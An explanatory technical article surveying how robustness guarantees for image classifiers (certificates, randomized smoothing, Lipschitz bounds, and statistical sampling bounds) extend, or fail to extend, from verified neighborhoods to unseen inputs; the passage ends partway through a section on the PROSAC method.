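# Extending neural network robustness guarantees from verified neighborhoods to unseen test inputs

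## The problem: verification covers only the points someone has chosen

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it labels a large set of examples well. Engineers then measure its accuracy on a test set, a separate collection of labeled examples not used in training. A network can score very well on the test set and still mislabel an input that looks ordinary to a person.

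*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a February 2017 blog post by Goodfellow and Papernot, defines an *adversarial example* as an input that an attacker designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. In the post's example, the attacker takes a picture of a panda, works out which small change to the pixel values will raise the network's score for another animal, and applies it. The network then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. The picture before the attack is the *clean input*. The picture that reaches the network is the *received input*, and whoever runs the network usually sees only that one. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that defense is difficult partly because it requires good outputs for every possible input, while models work well on only a tiny share of the inputs they might encounter.

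### Testing and verification

Goodfellow and Papernot discussed guarantees against such inputs in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a follow-up post from the same year. They began by distinguishing testing from verification. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means making a convincing case that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of situations.

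Suppose an engineer tests a classifier on 10,000 altered images and it misclassifies 40. The engineer now knows that at least 40 inputs cause failure, a lower bound that more testing can only raise. The post quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Security requires an upper bound, meaning confidence that at most a certain number of inputs cause failure, because an attacker can send inputs that the engineer never tried. For example, a model may resist the fast gradient sign method, which alters the image in a single step, and still fail against slower attacks that search for a better alteration.

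According to the post, testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional uses of machine learning, but security requires verification on unusual inputs that an attacker has crafted. Even statistical learning theory, which bounds error rates in advance, usually covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," the post concludes. Eight years later, the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly reported that engineers adopt many defenses because they appear to work in practice, without a security proof.

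### What a certificate proves

The neural network verifiers of 2017 did prove something, though it was narrow. They proved that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a specified neighborhood of one specified input. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. In the notation of Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

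for every x′:  d(x, x′) ≤ ε  ⟹  f(x′) = f(x)

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest change the property covers. The inputs within ε of x form a *ball* around x. Two common choices for d are the L∞ and L2 distances. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

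A *certificate* is a proof that the prediction stays the same everywhere within a stated distance of one input, called the *certified radius*. The nearest input that the network labels differently may be much farther away than the proof technique can establish.

Researchers score a whole classifier by counting certificates over a test set. The usual measure is now *certified accuracy at radius r*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used this measure to evaluate a method that labels an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it.

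| Test image | True label | Predicted label | Certified radius | Counts at r = 0.5 | Counts at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| B | dog | dog | 0.3 | no | no |
| C | truck | ship | 2.0 | no | no |
| D | bird | bird | 0.6 | yes | no |

Certified accuracy at radius 0 equals ordinary accuracy, 75%. It falls to 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0. Image C has the largest certified radius of the four, but it never counts toward certified accuracy because it shows a truck and the classifier provably labels it a ship throughout that radius. Computing certified accuracy requires the true label of each image, which a new image won't have.

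### Nobody can list the inputs in advance

Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits in this kind of verification. Engineers cannot list all the points x near which a classifier should be approximately constant, because nobody can imagine every input that will occur naturally in the future. The neighborhood they choose around each x is also somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers mostly substitute the test set for the missing list. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) says that ideally all "reasonable" inputs would be verified, but that this set is hard to define, so it verifies balls around test points instead. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) wrote that the set of relevant balls still has no formal characterization. They defended the substitute as a way to compare the robustness of different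 networks, but conceded that it guarantees nothing about balls around unseen inputs.

Measurements on MNIST, a standard collection of small gray images of handwritten digits, show how little the verified balls cover. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen computed the L∞ distance from each test image to its nearest neighbor in the test set. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most were much further. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that every pair of images of the same digit was more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 round of the field's annual verification competition. They counted 0% of the test images inside neighborhoods of the training images. Even an ordinary new digit therefore falls outside every verified ball.

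Verifying larger balls around training images does not solve this. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. An adversarial example that the network labels 8 is only 0.2 away from that training image, and the test image is farther away than that. A ball large enough to reach the test image would also contain the misclassified point, so no verifier could prove the ball robust.

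Their own proposal gives up the ball. Each unit in the networks they studied is either active or inactive for a given input. For the digit 1 they recorded the units that were active, or inactive, in at least 99% of the training images. They then had a verifier prove that the network labels *every* input with this activation pattern a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 follow the pattern, or 84%. This is a real advance on 0%, since the proof reaches images that nobody selected. It leaves the other 16% without a proof, though, and what it establishes is the network's label for anything that fits the pattern, whether or not a person would read it as a 1. (No test image of another digit happened to fit.)

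Most of the field still verifies robustness only within balls around chosen inputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on verification software, gives a practical reason: a full statement of what a model should do is often impractical to write, while local robustness remains well defined.

### The neighborhood is a convention

The ball became standard because it is a cheap way to get labels. To score a classifier on an altered image, a researcher needs to know what the image shows, and paying people to look at every one is slow. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explained that if the alteration is small enough, the researcher can reuse the original image's label. For this purpose, a bigger ball is better as long as the label still holds, and the ideal would be to score the classifier on all possible inputs. Goodfellow called this setup "a toy game", valuable for basic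 research but not a model of real security problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also describes the ball as a way to propagate labels, and notes that it covers only a small fraction of the input space.

How small depends heavily on the distance in use. Take a color image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Change every value by 8/255, that is, by eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. The L∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.03. The L2 distance is

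√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy at L2 radii from 0.5 to 3. The altered image's L2 distance from the original is about four times the largest of those radii and 24 times the smallest. An L2 ball of radius 3 allows a uniform change of only about two brightness steps per value. Yet a ball of radius 1 allows one pixel value to change by all 255 steps, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. Because the L2 and L∞ balls each contain images that the other excludes, a certificate for one does not guarantee robustness throughout the other.

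Neither distance measures how much a picture's content has changed. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each at exactly the same L∞ distance from the original. The picture still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a shift in color saturation, but the fourth alteration turned it into a picture of something else. Any L∞ ball around the original that includes the first three altered pictures also includes the fourth, so a classifier that gives the same label throughout that ball is wrong somewhere inside it.

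*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows that a classifier can be wrong even within the radius where its robustness has been proven. The paper tests an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at L∞ radius 0.4, using digits altered within that radius so that people would read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with human labelers on 60% of the images produced by an automated procedure and on 12% of those made by hand. The proof was sound, and the network kept its label as guaranteed, but the correct label had changed.

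Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance for defining these regions is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class nearer to each other than to inputs of any other class, anyone could classify a new input without error by copying the label of its nearest labeled example. So no one can expect to give a verifier a region of exactly the right shape before solving the classification problem.

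### Legal inputs

Goodfellow and Papernot proposed a more ambitious goal. Engineers would first define the set of *legal inputs*, meaning all the inputs they want the model to classify correctly, and then develop techniques that guarantee correct predictions for all of them. This set is often much larger than any test set.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) attempts to make such a set concrete. It proposes a contest in which the legal inputs are all unambiguous pictures of a bird or a bicycle, however an attacker produces them. A picture qualifies only if a panel of human judges agrees unanimously. The model may abstain from labeling a picture, but one confident mistake defeats it. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules also require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. People can apply this definition, but a verifier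 can't, because it needs a mathematical description of the set. The contest therefore relies on testing, and a defense wins the main prize if nobody breaks it for 90 days.

The 2017 post doubted that the goal is reachable, suggesting that perhaps no verification system will ever exist because no model will ever be fully robust and accurate. It singled out robustness near "new, previously unseen but legitimate inputs" as a challenge that seems difficult to overcome, and left open whether a "no free lunch" theorem rules it out. If full verification fails, the post expected something closer to testing to help, similar to fuzzing, in which security engineers run a program on many automatically generated inputs.

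### Three different claims

A guarantee for an unseen input could mean that the prediction is *stable*, meaning that no change within a stated distance of the input alters the label. A certificate proves this. A program can compute the certificate after the input arrives, so it doesn't need a list of future inputs.

A certificate does not prove that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model which is confidently wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input. Such a classifier is certified at every input and wrong most of the time. They add that the received input may already be an adversarial example with its own certificate. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius,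 the certificate does show that the clean input would have received the same label, but not that the label was right.

A guarantee for unseen inputs could also mean that *most future predictions will be both stable and correct*. This claim is about a population of inputs, so it needs an assumption about where they will come from. The usual assumption is that future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the test set. Goodfellow noted that an attacker can violate both parts of this assumption by choosing unusual inputs and by repeatedly sending one that the classifier gets wrong. Even a classifier that is right on 99% of natural inputs offers no protection against an attacker who has found one it misclassifies.

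## Proofs about single inputs: certificates computed when the input arrives

Whether a certificate helps with an unseen input depends on when it is computed. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) distinguishes offline from online certification. Offline certification computes certificates for a test set before the classifier is deployed. The result is an average over that set, which carries over only to future inputs from the same distribution. Online certification tries to compute a certificate for each input that reaches the running system. If it succeeds, the system returns the label. Otherwise the system *abstains*, returning no label, and a fallback such as a human operator takes over.

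Online certification has to be fast enough to run on every input, and exact verification usually isn't. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known algorithm can become impractically long as the network grows. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds avoid this problem by changing the classifier so that certificates are easier to compute.

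### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one, g, out of its votes:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c),  where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is random noise that adds to each pixel value an independent number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Earlier researchers had proved certified radii for this construction, but Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

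Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with the winning label's lead. The theorem holds for any classifier f, including networks of any size or design.

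For simplicity, suppose there are only two labels, cat and dog, and f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as cat. If an attacker changes x by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too. We don't know how f labels the shifted copies, so the proof considers the worst f that is consistent with the original vote.

That worst case turns out to be simple. Its cat and dog regions meet at a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attacker's direction of travel. To give cat a share of p_A at the original position, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving x toward it by a distance ‖δ‖ reduces cat's share to

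Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f with the same vote at the original input gives "cat" at least as large a share after the shift by δ, so the result also holds for the real network.

Take σ = 0.5 and suppose that p_A is at least 0.9. The runner-up then has at most 0.1, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attack of size 0.4 could cut cat's share from 90% to about 68%, and one of size 0.64 could cut it to half. The noise is far larger than either attack, with a typical L2 length of about 194 for σ = 0.5 in a 224 × 224 color image. Because ordinary training images lack such noise, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

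### Estimating the vote

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
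4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies receive the guessed label, the lower bound is about 0.900 and the radius is again 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Even if all 100,000 copies receive it, the lower bound is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, however robust the classifier is.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the label can change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) considers even this rate unsuitable for security-critical uses, and says that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. However, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. Computing time is a clearer drawback, since certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds.

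In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 test images. Later versions first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that removes noise, so that an ordinary classifier can label it. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, best known for generating images, are highly effective denoisers and have given state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf parts.

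### Lipschitz bounds

A classifier normally computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A *Lipschitz bound* L is an upper limit on how much the list of scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the top score leads by a wide margin and the scores can change only slowly, an attacker has to move the input a long way to alter the label. For the L2 distance, the certificate given by Brau and colleagues is

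certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because a change to the input can lower the top score and raise the second one at the same time. With L = 1 and scores of 2.1 for cat and 1.4 for dog, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. Computing it takes one run of the network and no sampling.

A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' bounds always gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, even if no real input makes all ten do so at once. Researchers therefore design every layer to have a bound of 1 and train the network to produce wide margins. Without a known bound, a wide margin is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show this with a small photograph on which an ordinary network's top score leads by 10.2 but loses that lead within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded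 network has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same photograph.

This method restricts the choice of network. The standard attention layer used in transformers has no finite Lipschitz bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues borrow some transformer design ideas but leave out attention. They build networks of up to two billion parameters from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Their certified accuracies are the highest for Lipschitz-bounded networks as of 2026. The table below includes CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

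| Method | Images | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |

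The two Lipschitz results on ImageNet come from separate models, each trained for its own radius. At radius 1.0, the 2019 smoothed classifier still has the higher certified accuracy, but its certificates have a small chance of error and take much longer to compute. Every method in the table gives a correct, certified label for fewer than half of the ImageNet test images.

### Global robustness

Because a Lipschitz bound holds across the whole input space, it can support a claim about all inputs at once. Local robustness cannot hold everywhere, since a classifier that uses more than one label must change its answer somewhere, and inputs next to that boundary have almost no radius. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, solve this by letting the classifier abstain near the boundary. They call a classifier F ε-globally robust if

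for all x₁, x₂:  ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε  ⟹  F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F abstains on at least one of them

Such a classifier has an extra output for abstaining. Its score is the highest that any other label could reach, relative to the top label, after a change of a chosen size to the input. If this score exceeds the top label's, the network abstains. Otherwise, the top label has a certificate for that size of change.

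A classifier is ε-globally robust if it returns a label only when that label's certified radius is at least ε/2. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart received different labels. Their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels, which is impossible. This argument covers every possible input, including images of pure static.

The property guarantees only stability. Leino and colleagues note that a classifier can satisfy the definition by abstaining on every input, and one that gives every input the same label satisfies it too. The property also does not determine how often the classifier will abstain on real inputs. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues' network labeled 63% of test images correctly with a certificate at L2 radius 1.58, a record at the time.

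The proof also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues report that another team found exploitable errors in the reference code for this method while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. More generally, the usual algorithm for bounding a layer approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

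Global robustness is much harder to check in a network that was not designed for it. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) describes the basic approach, in which a verifier represents two linked copies of the network. One copy receives an input and the other receives a slightly changed version, and the verifier bounds how far apart their outputs can be. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that the best earlier algorithm could handle at most several thousand neurons, and they raised that limit to more than 10,000. Both algorithms are approximate, so the bound they compute may be larger than the true difference. Exact global verification was therefore limited to networks of at most a few thousand neurons, which is tiny for image classification.

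### When engineers can write down the legal inputs

The valid inputs to some small networks are easy to describe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact verifier, and applied it to networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network takes a few measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores a short list of advisories to the pilot.

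Every measurement has a known physical range, so engineers can describe all legal inputs as limits on a few numbers. They can also state a requirement for a whole region of inputs, such as how the network must score "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A proof then covers every encounter in that region, including those nobody has simulated. It can establish more than stability because the requirement specifies acceptable behavior. Photographs have no such description, as the bird-or-bicycle contest illustrated.

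### What the received input reveals about the clean one

A deployed image classifier therefore has to rely on certificates that it computes for the input it receives. Suppose an attacker can change a clean input x by an L2 distance of at most r, and the classifier receives the result, x′. As explained in the previous section, a certified radius greater than r at x′ shows that the classifier gives x the same label as x′.

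An attacker might instead try to remove the certificate. How far the attacker can shrink it follows from a result that Cohen and colleagues cite in a footnote. When the input moves by some distance, Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most that distance divided by σ. The exact radius, taking the runner-up's share as 1 − p_A, is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so it falls by at most the distance moved:

radius at x′ ≥ radius at x − r

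If the clean input has a certified radius greater than 2r, the received input still has one greater than r. The same holds for Lipschitz certificates. The table below applies this to a system that faces attacks of size up to r = 0.5 and returns a label only when the certified radius exceeds 0.5.

| Exact radius at the clean input | Lowest possible radius after the attack | What the attacker can achieve |
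|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | nothing, since the system still returns the original label |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | an abstention |
| 0.3 | none, since the label can change | an abstention |

In the last row, the attacker may change the label, but the system will not return the new one. If the new label had a certified radius above 0.5, the clean input would lie within that radius of the perturbed input and would already have had the same label.

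The drop in certified accuracy from radius r to 2r shows how often an attacker may be able to make the system abstain on inputs it classifies correctly. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50, certified accuracy is 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. If r = 0.5, the classifier's label is correct on at least 46% of the test images under any perturbation of size up to r. On 37%, the system is also sure to return that label, apart from small sampling errors. On the other 9%, the label stays correct, but an attacker may be able to shrink the certificate until the system abstains.

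Larger attacks require more noise. At r = 1.0 the same classifier is useless for this purpose, because its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 0%, as the limit of 1.9 on its certificates implies. With σ = 1.00, certified accuracy is 33% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. (The paper's main results table lists the 19% under σ = 0.50, which looks like an error, since the appendix gives it under σ = 1.00.)

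A similar argument works for attacks that paste a patch onto an image, where the change may be large but covers a small area. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that label every pixel. Its method hides one strip of the image at a time, fills the gap with a reconstruction, and accepts a pixel's label only if all versions agree on it. At least one strip hides the whole patch, so that version is identical for the clean and the attacked image. A pixel that passes the check in both images must therefore have the same label in both. With strips wide enough for a patch covering 1% of the image, an average of 63% of pixels passed in clean images from a standard set of scenes.

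### The objection that mistakes have certificates too

Attacked inputs can have certificates too, so Cullen and colleagues warn that certified guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security" when users overinterpret them. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

The argument about received inputs applies to part of this objection. If an attack of size at most r changed the label, the certified radius at the received input cannot exceed r, and a system that requires a larger radius will reject that input. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the label stays constant when the attacker's limit falls within the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that a manipulation of limited size made no difference to the label. It doesn't show whether anyone altered the input, so Lorenz and colleagues go too far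 when they write that it can guarantee that the input "was not manipulated by an attacker".

The rest of the objection still holds, because a wrong label can have a valid certificate even if a larger radius is required. The limit r is also an assumption about the attacker that cannot be checked from the received input. For instance, a small rotation of a photograph can produce a large L2 change. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend giving only trusted people access to the certificates.

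### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who cannot change the returned label may still be able to stop the system from returning one. Cohen and colleagues describe such an attack on their faster prediction procedure, which returns a label without a radius and abstains when the vote is too close. The attacker looks for a change to the input that leaves the correct label with just over half of the votes. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but the sampled votes are too close to identify it reliably, so the procedure abstains at a high rate.

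Tests on ordinary images do not reveal this weakness, because nobody has altered those images to cause abstentions. In such tests on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000.

Attackers can also cause abstentions by tampering with training. Lorenz and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made certification fail when the attacker added a trigger to an input. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of inputs with certificates by up to 95 percentage points when the trigger was present, and the defenses they tried had little or no effect.

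The harm this does depends on the fallback. If human operators review every rejected input, an attacker can overload them. If the fallback is a simpler program, the attacker can choose when the system has to rely on it. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a spam filter with a car's obstacle detector, which has to produce an answer in real time.

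## Statistical guarantees: from a test sample to inputs not yet seen

A certificate describes one input, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy a classifier also needs to know how often it will label future inputs correctly with a large enough certified radius. Suppose that the test images and the future images are an *i.i.d. sample*, meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. Then certified accuracy at radius r on the test set estimates the probability that the classifier will label the next image correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This estimate requires samples from the distribution, but not a list of the future images.

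### The margin of error

Like an opinion poll, a test set gives an estimate with a margin of error. If a share p of n test images counts as a success, the usual margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Cohen and colleagues' 49% on ImageNet was measured on 500 images, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.022, or about 4 percentage points. The true probability plausibly lies between 45% and 53%. With 10,000 images, the margin would be about 1 point.

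This calculation assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the classifier. But at each radius, Cohen and colleagues reported the best result among several noise levels on those same 500 images, which biases the 49% slightly upward. Each image's smoothing certificate also has at most a 0.1% chance of error, which matters much less here.

### Rare failures need enormous samples

If a classifier fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

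A perfect score on 10,000 images is still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, an engineer needs about three million trials with no failures. At the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed per ImageNet photograph, certifying three million photographs would take one graphics card about ten years, and every photograph would need a true label. Each certificate would also need a chance of error much smaller than one in a thousand.

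Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to robustness tests. When an attack finds no adversarial example near an image, counting that image as a success assumes that the attack would have found one if one existed.

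The rule of three covers only samples with no failures, and every ImageNet classifier in the previous section failed on more than half of the test images. Estimating a failure rate that isn't zero takes more data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size, which is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. Estimating a rate to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 inputs, and estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 184 million.

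Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, address the shortage of data by drawing inputs from a probabilistic program. The program takes a label and builds a random example of it from parts that a domain expert has specified, so it can produce as many labeled inputs as the test requires. However, the guarantee is about the program's outputs, and it carries over to real inputs only as far as the two have similar distributions.

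### Probably approximately global robustness

A narrower claim is easier to support. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, ask only whether a network's confident predictions are stable. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a large i.i.d. sample of inputs. They need no labels.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence and its robustness. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula called softmax computes from the network's scores. Robustness is the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, as measured by an attack or a verifier.
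3. Plot each input as a point, with confidence on one axis and robustness on the other. For a chosen confidence κ and distance ρ, the counterexamples are the inputs with confidence of at least κ and robustness below ρ. They occupy one corner of the plot.
4. Find a corner that contains no sampled points, and conclude that a new input will land there with probability less than ε.

The last step works if the sample is an *ε-net*, a set of points that hits every corner whose probability is at least ε. When an ε-net misses a corner, that corner's probability must be below ε. A random sample of n inputs is an ε-net, except with probability δ/2, once n satisfies

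n ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2n))

The formula leaves out a term that is negligible at the sizes used here. It does not include the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the argument uses only the two-dimensional plot. The 2 in front of ln(2n) is the VC dimension of the corners, a measure of how flexibly a family of regions can pick out points.

For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a sample size of 989,534 inputs. An engineer who fixed κ and ρ before looking at the data could reach the same ε with about 53,000. The larger sample lets the engineer choose the corner after seeing the data, because the guarantee covers every corner at once.

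Confident predictions may themselves be rare, so a small ε is not enough. If at least a share p_min of inputs have confidence κ or more, then

P(robustness < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min

The same sample shows which values of κ enough inputs reach, and the remaining δ/2 covers the chance of error in that step. With p_min = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, so fewer than 1% of the inputs with confidence κ or more have robustness below ρ. The chance of drawing a sample for which this guarantee fails is at most 1%.

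An engineer can turn this into a lookup table. Suppose the lowest robustness among all sampled inputs with confidence of at least 0.9 is 0.04. When the network labels a new input with confidence 0.9, the table returns 0.04. The lookup takes one run of the network and no proof.

But the 1% is an average over all inputs at or above 0.9, and inputs at exactly 0.9 could be worse than average. Blohm and colleagues therefore give a second bound for the whole table. The probability that a new input is less robust than its table entry is below ε times the number of distinct entries. Their largest tables for ε = 0.0001 had 60 entries, so the bound for those tables is 0.6%.

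The guarantee covers only stability, so a confident misclassification counts as a success if the label is hard to change. It also applies only to clean inputs, because an attacker's image is not drawn from the sampled distribution. In Goodfellow and Papernot's example, the network classified the altered panda image as a gibbon with high confidence. The table can show that few clean images are easy to attack, but it does not let a deployed system decide whether to trust a particular input, as a certificate would.

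### How the guarantees fared on test data

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them with a training method designed to improve robustness. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters, while the exact global methods they cite handle at most a few hundred. They built a lookup table in each of 230 runs and compared it with 10,000 test images that had not been used in training or sampling. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantees.

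With δ = 0.01, one would expect only two or three of 230 runs to fail, but 19 were inconsistent. Some of these may be noise in the comparison, because only about 100 test images remain at the highest confidence levels, and two fragile ones would exceed a limit of 1%. The excesses were also small, with a worst observed rate of 1.7%. Blohm and colleagues also found that the violations clustered. Five of the six for one MNIST network came from a single split of the data, which suggests that the sample in that split did not represent the test images well.

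The samples are generally a weak point. Blohm and colleagues didn't have 989,534 fresh images, so they picked images at random from a validation set of 10,000 or 12,000 and added a little noise to each pick. They used each image 80 to 100 times on average. The result is an i.i.d. sample of noisy copies of those images, but not of new digits or photographs.

The other weakness is how robustness was measured. In 150 of the runs, Blohm and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in many small steps until the label flips. The nearest adversarial example may be closer than the one the attack finds, so this method can overstate robustness. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, certificates give a lower bound, and the gap between them is often large. Comparing the table with test images cannot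 reveal this error, because the same attack measured both.

The other 80 runs used a verifier that computes a distance within which the label provably cannot change. Their guarantees hold even if the true robustness is greater. They require more computation, so Blohm and colleagues used only 31,635 samples and a limit of 5% instead of 1%. Each run still took about four hours for a network of about 1.7 million parameters.

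### Testing against a named attack

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept the reliance on attacks and state it in the guarantee. They define a model's adversarial risk as the probability that it labels an input correctly before an attack and wrongly afterwards. The attacker can choose the attack's settings, such as the number and size of its steps. PROSAC therefore tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds a limit α under at least one setting, and declares the model safe only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

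For each setting, the procedure attacks a set of labeled calibration images and computes a p-value, which is small if so few attacks succeed that the result would be unlikely for a model with a risk above α. It then compares the largest p-value over all settings with a threshold ζ. Because running every setting would be slow, the procedure uses a search algorithm to look for the worst one and lowers the threshold to allow for search errors.

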